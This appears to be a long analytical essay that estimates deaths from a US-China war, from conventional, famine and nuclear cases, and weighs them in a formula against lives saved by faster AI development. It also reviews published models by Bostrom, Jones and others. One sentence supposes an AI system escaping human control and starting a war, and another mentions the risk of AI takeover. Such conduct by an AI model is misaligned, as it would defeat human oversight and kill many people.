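The CSIS games suggest that a short war over Taiwan would kill about 13,000 Americans and Chinese in three weeks, not counting Taiwanese and Japanese losses. According to the same commenter, *War Between the US and China* assumes that a limited war would kill 25,000 Americans and Chinese and more than 200,000 Taiwanese. This is one scenario, not a statistical estimate, but it shows that most of the dead might be Taiwanese.

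A longer war can kill millions even when both powers keep it to one peninsula, as they did in Korea. The Korean War killed about 900,000 soldiers in Clauset's data, and most estimates put the total, including civilians, between 2 and 3 million. The Second World War killed nearly 17 million in battle by the same measure and perhaps 60 to 80 million altogether, including the victims of genocide, bombing, hunger and disease. The death toll of a long war between the United States and China could fall anywhere in this range, or below it if both sides fought mainly with ships, aircraft and missiles.

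Battle deaths are often the smaller part of a war's death toll. In 2008, the Geneva Declaration Secretariat estimated that recent conflicts had caused about four indirect deaths, mostly from disease and malnutrition, for each violent death. Most of those wars were in poor countries with weak health services. The ratio would probably start lower in Taiwan, which has good hospitals, but a long blockade could cut off the fuel that generates their electricity.

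Lost trade could kill people who live nowhere near the fighting. Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady (2011) found that in developing countries, a 1 per cent fall in income per person was associated with 0.24 to 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. Bloomberg Economics expected a blockade of Taiwan to cut the world's income by 5 per cent. If developing countries, which have about 120 million births a year, lost the same share of their income, between 140,000 and 240,000 more infants would die in a year. The increase would be about twice as large in a year of war. Poor countries that trade little with East Asia might lose less income. Still, a limited war could plausibly kill more infants in Africa and South Asia than soldiers in the Taiwan Strait.

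War can kill millions of people through food shortages. About 3 million died in the Bengal famine of 1943, after Japan's conquest of Burma cut off rice imports. Inflation and British wartime policy caused much of the starvation, so the loss of trade alone is a poor guide to how many people will starve.

### Deaths in a nuclear war

The two atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. A limited nuclear exchange today could kill fewer people if the targets were ships at sea, or many times more if they were large cities. Researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO in 2019 and estimated 34 million deaths within hours, excluding later deaths from fallout or the collapse of services.

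The largest estimates include famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and cool the land enough to ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries for six amounts of soot. Three of them show the range:

| Weapons used, all on cities and industry | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food two years later |
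|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small bombs, India and Pakistan | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 larger bombs, India and Pakistan | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 bombs, US, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that countries stop trading food, that farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places, and that each country gives as many people as possible the minimum they need to survive and gives the rest nothing. The first two assumptions raise the figures. The third lowers them, because dividing too little food more equally could starve everyone.

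China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. A war between China and the United States could produce more soot than the Indian and Pakistani cases or much less. The amount would depend a good deal on the targets, because a city contains far more to burn than missile silos in a desert.

Critics have concentrated on the smoke. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war with 100 small bombs and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have a lasting effect on the climate. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman's team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that both results were possible. With enough fuel, the smoke rose high and stayed for years, but with less fuel, rain removed most of it within weeks.

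Later work has also questioned the assumption that farming would not adapt. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the largest soot case would cut world maize production by about 80 per cent, and that switching to faster-maturing varieties would recover only a modest part of the loss. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) were more hopeful, calculating that continued trade and a rapid shift to foods that need little sunlight could in principle feed the survivors even in that case. But governments have banned food exports during much milder shortages, so they might not keep trading food after a nuclear war.

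The US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and found large uncertainties at almost every step from the explosions to their effect on harvests. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* says that estimates of the probability of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and "span the spectrum from zero to certainty". Xia's famine figures seem best read as what could happen if cities burned fiercely and trade collapsed. They are not a central estimate for a war between the United States and China.

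### Death ranges by type of war

The ranges below join low and high cases from different sources, so they are not confidence intervals.

| Type of war | Killed in the fighting | Other deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited conventional war over Taiwan | 13,000 to 225,000 | 140,000 to 480,000 infants a year from lost income | CSIS games; *War Between the US and China*; Baird and colleagues with Bloomberg's losses |
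| Long conventional war between great powers | 0.9 to 17 million | 1 to 65 million | Korean War and Second World War |
| Limited nuclear exchange on cities | 0.1 to 27 million | Few to 255 million, mostly from famine | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Xia and colleagues' smallest case |
| Large nuclear war | 34 to 360 million | Unknown, up to 5.3 billion from famine | Princeton simulation; Xia and colleagues' largest case |

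The famine figures are the weakest, because they depend on how much soot rises and what governments do afterwards, and nobody has observed either. They also matter most, because in Xia's cases famine kills about 9 to 15 times as many people as the bombs do. The estimated death toll therefore depends largely on whether famine is left out or counted in full. The estimate for a limited conventional war is also weak, because its upper end comes from a single scenario, but better war games could improve it fairly cheaply.

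## Counting the risk of war in a humanitarian account of AI speed

To compare the deaths in a war with the lives that faster AI would save, both have to go into one sum. Suppose that a policy brings advanced AI one year sooner than it would otherwise have arrived. Its effect is

net lives saved = B + E − r(D + F)

- B is the number of deaths that the earlier benefits avert, for example through new medicines.
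- E is the number of deaths avoided because people spend a year less exposed to the existing risk of war, if advanced AI lowers that risk.
- r is the added risk of war that the faster pace causes.
- D is the number of people the war would kill.
- F is the number of people who die because the war delays AI's benefits.

The faster pace saves lives on balance as long as r is below the break-even risk, which is

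(B + E)/(D + F)

### Break-even risks with assumed numbers

The figures in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the sum behaves. B is 1 million and E is zero.

| War deaths (D) | Deaths from delayed benefits (F) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 | Above 100% |
| 20 million | 0 | 5 percentage points |
| 20 million | 5 million | 4 percentage points |
| 2 billion | 0 | 0.05 percentage points |

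In the first row, faster AI would save lives on balance even if it made the war certain, because the war kills fewer people than the earlier benefits save. In the last row, an added 1-in-2,000 chance of war is enough to cancel the benefit. The third row assumes that the war delays AI's benefits by five years and that each year of delay results in 1 million deaths.

B could be far from 1 million. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Setting B at 1 million therefore assumes that getting AI a year earlier prevents about 1.6 per cent of one year's deaths. Slow clinical trials do not necessarily reduce B. If every new drug needs five years of trials, a drug discovered a year earlier still reaches patients a year earlier. B is smaller if there are too few trial sites or hospitals to keep up with new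 treatments, because getting AI a year earlier then brings treatment forward by less than a year.

A larger B also makes a war more harmful, because the war delays larger benefits. If B is 10 million and the war delays benefits by five years, F is 50 million. The break-even risk for a war that kills 20 million is then about 14 points, compared with 50 if F is left out. With a five-year delay and E at zero, the break-even risk cannot exceed 20 points, however good the medicines are, because each year gained carries a risk of losing five.

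### How rare, enormous wars dominate the sum

Nobody knows which war a faster pace would cause, so D has to be an average over many possible wars. Suppose that 90 per cent of the added wars kill 500,000 people, 9 per cent kill 20 million and 1 per cent kill 2 billion. The average is 22.25 million deaths, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the rarest case. Each percentage point of added risk then adds 222,500 expected deaths. With B at 1 million and E and F at zero, the break-even added risk is about 4.5 percentage points.

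That result depends heavily on the share of wars that kill 2 billion people. The table below shows the result for different values of this share, with the share of the smallest wars adjusted to offset each change.

| Share of added wars that kill 2 billion | Average deaths | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.3 million | 23.5 points |
| 1% | 22.25 million | 4.5 points |
| 5% | 102 million | 1 point |

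No evidence can distinguish a share of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. The figure of 2 billion deaths is also uncertain, because most of them would come from famine.

The fairest way to handle the extreme cases on both sides is to publish the result with and without them, to show readers how much depends on them. Leaving out only the worst case cuts the average to 2.3 million deaths and raises the break-even risk to 44 points, but uncertainty about a famine is a poor reason to give it a probability of zero. It would also be inconsistent to leave out the famine while counting a cure for ageing among AI's benefits, since the cure is equally speculative.

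Averages may also understate how bad the worst case is. A certain loss of 1 million lives and a 0.05 per cent chance of losing 2 billion have the same expected number of deaths. Many people would still prefer the first, because a war that killed a quarter of humanity could destroy the governments and hospitals that the survivors needed. Anyone who cares about future generations has a further reason to fear such a war, because civilisation might never recover from it.

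### Whether less time at risk makes up for a riskier journey

The size of E depends on how far advanced AI would reduce the yearly risk of war. If it cut that risk by h, then E is h × D for each year gained, and with F at zero the break-even risk becomes

B/D + h

For very deadly wars, B/D is tiny and h can matter more. The forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe are equivalent to an annual risk of between 0.05 and 0.25 per cent. If every such catastrophe killed 2 billion people and advanced AI halved the risk, the break-even risk would rise from 0.05 percentage points to between 0.075 and 0.175. Rendall and colleagues consider it statistically almost certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, which gives some support to this case for speed. But E could also be negative. If superintelligence undermined nuclear deterrence, as Katzke and Futerman fear, getting it a year earlier would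 add a year of greater danger.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the fullest argument for a positive E. It studies existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, which is much narrower than war. In its first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. A society that develops faster spends less time in each dangerous stage, so its total risk falls, provided some later stage is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so risk first rises with development and then falls.

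Their worked example starts with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Leaping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

The argument is weaker if change itself causes the danger, as it does when a sudden shift in power leads to a preventive war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this too, by letting the yearly risk rise with the speed of change raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the time taken, so with no change in policy the total risk is multiplied by

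2^(power − 1)

If the power is 0.5, the total risk falls by about 29 per cent. If it is 1, the total risk stays the same, and if it is 1.5, the risk rises by about 41 per cent. Nobody has measured this power for war. Bargaining theory suggests that it could be well above 1 near the threshold at which a state decides to attack, and close to zero far below that threshold.

The optimistic result of their first model also holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology accelerates. In that case, humanity may survive indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows too fast. AI speeding up while diplomacy keeps its usual pace is more like this case than like a balanced acceleration.

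International rivalry also makes it less certain that wealth brings safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion, objects that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, including nuclear war. If they are right, governments fall far short of the sensible policy that the more hopeful models assume.

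Both r and E could therefore be positive, because a faster approach to advanced AI could be more dangerous and the years after it safer. Kreps, in effect, thinks r is negative, while Brundage thinks it is positive.

### Counting the same deaths twice

The easiest mistake is to count E twice. If a forecaster compares the total chance of war over 20 years with faster and slower AI, the difference already includes any safer years after advanced AI arrives. That difference can be used as r only if E is set to zero. If E is counted separately, r must cover only the extra danger that the faster pace creates.

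In the earlier comparison of fast and slow progress, for example, a tenser approach to AGI added 2 points to the 20-year risk of war, and the calmer years afterwards removed 1. The sum can use either a net added risk of 1 point without E, or an added risk of 2 points with an E worth 1 point. Using the net risk of 1 point and also including E would count the calmer years twice and reduce the added risk to zero.

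F can also be double counted. If an economist's estimate of B already allows for the chance that a war interrupts medical progress, subtracting F removes the same lives again. People killed in a war also cannot die later because a medicine was delayed. If a war kills a quarter of humanity and the need for the medicine is evenly spread, F should be about a quarter lower.

Famine and lost income belong in D if the war causes them directly, while F should cover only deaths that AI's benefits would have prevented. The other dangers of a race, such as losing control of AI, need their own entries. If an AI system that had escaped human control started a war, the war's victims should be counted under either war or loss of control, but not both.

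### Acting on a guess

Some opponents of regulation draw too sharp a contrast between AI's benefits, which they call certain, and its dangers, which they call speculative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, quotes McGinnis, who contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" with the lack of consensus about existential risk. It is fairly certain that AI will help medicine, but we can only guess how many lives one extra year of progress would save, and the value of r is also a guess.

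A decision-maker who has to use a guess should average over the plausible values of r instead of picking the most likely one. Suppose r has a 50 per cent chance of being zero, a 25 per cent chance of being minus 1 point and a 25 per cent chance of being plus 3 points. The most likely value is zero, but the average is plus half a point, which adds about 111,000 expected deaths with the mix of wars used above.

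Multiplying an average r by an average D can still give too low a figure if the two rise together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be modest or overwhelming. If it is modest, r is zero and an average war kills 2 million people. If it is overwhelming, r is 2 percentage points and an average war kills 42.5 million, because states fight harder when they think their survival is at stake. Multiplying the average r of 1 percentage point by the average D of 22.25 million gives 222,500 deaths, but the correct figure is 425,000. B would probably also be larger if AI is overwhelming. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) makes a similar point about extinction, which seems most likely in the same circumstances where AI could raise living standards most.

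Some decisions do not require a good estimate of r. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes cost-benefit analysis from the search for cost-effective precautions, and reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours the least costly means of reducing a catastrophic risk. A reliable channel for reporting AI incidents might lower the risk of war without delaying any medicine, so it would be worth having even if r were tiny. Justifying a long pause in AI development requires much better evidence, because a pause would lead to many deaths if r is small.

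### Whether the race or the attacker is responsible

Suppose an American company speeds up its research to cure cancer, and China bombs its data centres. It seems odd to blame the company for the deaths, because the Chinese government chose to attack when it could have protested or negotiated.

But the sum is meant to compare what would happen under two policies, so it has to include deaths that a policy makes more likely, whoever is at fault. The benefits also depend on other people's choices, since regulators must approve the cancer drug, governments must buy it and doctors must prescribe it. An accountant who credits the company with lives saved through those decisions cannot leave out war deaths just because another government made the final decision.

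Responsibility still matters for how governments should respond to threats. If the United States slowed down whenever a rival threatened war, the rival would have a reason to threaten more often. In the long run, giving in could then lead to a higher risk of war as well as fewer medicines. Someone estimating r should therefore compare lasting policies, including how rivals would adapt to them, and not just responses to one crisis. Adaptation can also favour restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a state decides to race, its rival becomes more likely to race too.

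### Who gains and who is harmed

Counting each death equally treats an 85-year-old who dies of heart disease and a 20-year-old who dies in a war as the same loss. Suppose instead that each person saved by AI's earlier benefits gains ten years of life, while each war victim loses 40. With B at 1 million, the break-even risk for a war that kills 20 million then falls from 5 percentage points to 1.25. This adjustment disappears if advanced AI also stops ageing, because everyone who survives until it arrives could then expect a very long life.

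In a related argument, Bostrom says that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch of superintelligence, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from the gamble, and many of the old and sick cannot wait for a safer one. He rejects the view that years of life beyond about 70 add little, which would favour the young and a slower pace. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

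War complicates Bostrom's argument because many victims of a war would also be among the worst off, including infants in poor countries and people who already struggle to buy food. Giving extra weight to the poor raises D and F as well as B, and it is unclear which side of the sum increases more.

The victims of a war may also have little say in the policy that makes it more likely. Most of the dead in a limited war could be Taiwanese, while American and Chinese companies and governments largely decide how fast AI advances. A total of lives saved does not show this imbalance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on how countries can compete in AI, judges success by the benefits left after accidents, misuse and disruption. It explicitly sets aside how gains and losses are distributed between rich and poor or across generations.

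Measuring everything in money would add another bias. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the American government's value of about $10 million per life. Governments in poorer countries often use much lower figures, so in a worldwide total in dollars, the life of one American patient could count as much as the lives of many African infants.

### How published accounts treat war

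Several economists and philosophers have calculated how fast AI should arrive or how much danger is worth accepting for it. None of them seems to have quantified the added risk of war.

Bostrom asks when superintelligence would be best for people who are alive now. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since

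1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. He then assumes that safety improves over time, which makes some delay worthwhile. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years.

This model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The overstatement matters less for a delay of several decades, because most people now alive would die in that time anyway.

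Bostrom treats war as a background danger. He lists a major war among the ways the world could become deadlier as AGI approaches, and concludes that people should then wait less before launching it. In his simple formula, if the yearly death rate doubled, the best delay with an initial risk of 50 per cent would fall from about nine years to four. This reasoning makes sense for a war that would happen at any pace of development, but if faster development makes war more likely, the danger becomes a reason to slow down. Bostrom also warns that a pause could lead to conflict if countries accused each other of cheating. His calculations have no term for a war caused by faster development, although in many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI sooner than developers otherwise would.

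A commenter on the LessWrong page for Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to use the paper as a general argument for acceleration, even though its calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethical view, and he writes in the paper that it does not support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

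*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones, weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but also carries a yearly chance of killing everyone. In one version, if that chance is 1 per cent, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the chance is 2 per cent, it is best to stop at once. In another version, where extra income matters much less to people who are already rich, the best period at 1 per cent falls to 4.5 years. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also lengthens lives, because longer lives offset early deaths directly.

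His basic model includes only outcomes in which everybody dies or everybody lives, so it cannot account for a war that kills 20 million people. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends the model to pauses, shows how fragile such results can be. Its author later found a coding error, and the corrected program makes a pause the best choice in some cases.

In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing a risk of extinction from AI. If the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending could remove half of it, his answer is 15.8 per cent of national income. The dangers he describes are malicious users and superintelligence itself. He notes that other risks could enter through the discount factor, which sets how much the future is worth today. Adding war this way would lower the value of the future and so reduce how much seems worth spending. This might be right for a war unrelated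 to AI, but a war that an AI race makes more likely belongs among the risks the spending is meant to reduce.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and concentrates on the risk of AI taking over. If that risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. The paper says the total risk is greater than the risk it analyzes, and war could be part of the difference.

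Writers on international security discuss war more directly but do not count its deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five possible AI catastrophes, which they define as events at least as bad as the death of 100 million people. They also accept that getting AI's welfare benefits earlier is a reason for speed. They rank the outcomes for states but do not estimate how many lives are at stake.

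| Account | What it weighs | How it treats war |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Longer lives against death from AI | A background danger, and a possible result of a badly run pause |
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Growth and health against extinction | No term for it in the basic model |
| Jones, on spending | Income against extinction | Could enter as a discount on the future |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Growth against existential catastrophe | An existing danger that progress may reduce |
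| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | A state's gains from racing against several catastrophes | A cost of racing, without a death toll |

### Slowing down alone or by agreement

A slowdown by one country may cause fewer deaths than one that both countries agree to, because the rival keeps developing AI. Suppose that the United States is four months ahead of China and stops for a year. China reaches the American level after four months and continues, so the most advanced AI is delayed by only four months. If China shares the resulting medicines, the pause causes about 333,000 deaths instead of 1 million. If a war would kill 22.25 million people on average, the American pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of war by 1.5 percentage points. An agreed one-year pause would have to lower the risk by 4.5 points.

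An agreement might well achieve a larger reduction, because neither country would fear falling behind. Bostrom finds a pause by the leader attractive partly because it ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks an international ban might become permanent, which would make the lost benefits far greater than 1 million lives. He is more open to a limited arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

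The payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why governments may not choose the option that saves the most lives. Each state gets 3 if both hold back, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Advocates of racing would give each state 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 after considering the dangers, including war. An agreement then looks more valuable, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not sure that racing is right, even against a rival that is certain to race.

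A narrower slowdown is easier to justify. IFP wants any near-term policy to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI and to avoid putting cautious countries at a disadvantage. If the two governments limited only the riskiest automated AI research, and this caused 200,000 extra deaths a year instead of 1 million, the agreement would have to lower the risk of war by only 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile.

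### The best case for speed and the best case for caution

An advocate of speed can argue that 1 million is far too low for B. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of the world's deaths, accelerating it by a year would save 6.2 million people. Even if a war delayed those benefits by five years, the break-even risk with the same mix of wars would be about 12 points. If AI prevented nearly all deaths, as Bostrom's more hopeful assumptions imply, the break-even risk would rise to about 19 points.

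Such a large effect on the risk of war is hard to believe. Metaculus users put the total chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 15 per cent. To cancel the benefit, a single year of acceleration would have to raise that to 27 per cent in the first of these cases, and to about 19.5 per cent even with B at 1 million. The case for speed is stronger still if advanced AI makes later wars less likely.

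A cautious person can reply that the total chance of war matters less than the chance of the worst wars. Suppose that a year's acceleration raises the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 by a tenth, from the experts' median forecast of 5 per cent to 5.5 per cent, and that such a catastrophe kills 200 million people on average. That adds 1 million expected deaths, which cancels the benefit if B is 1 million. If the starting point is instead the superforecasters' 1 per cent, the same relative increase adds 200,000 expected deaths, and acceleration is still worthwhile.

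The case for caution is also stronger if a slowdown can exempt medical AI. The lives lost by waiting could then be a small fraction of B, and even a modest reduction in the risk of nuclear war might outweigh that loss. An advocate of speed would have to show that a selective slowdown is impractical or would make war more likely.
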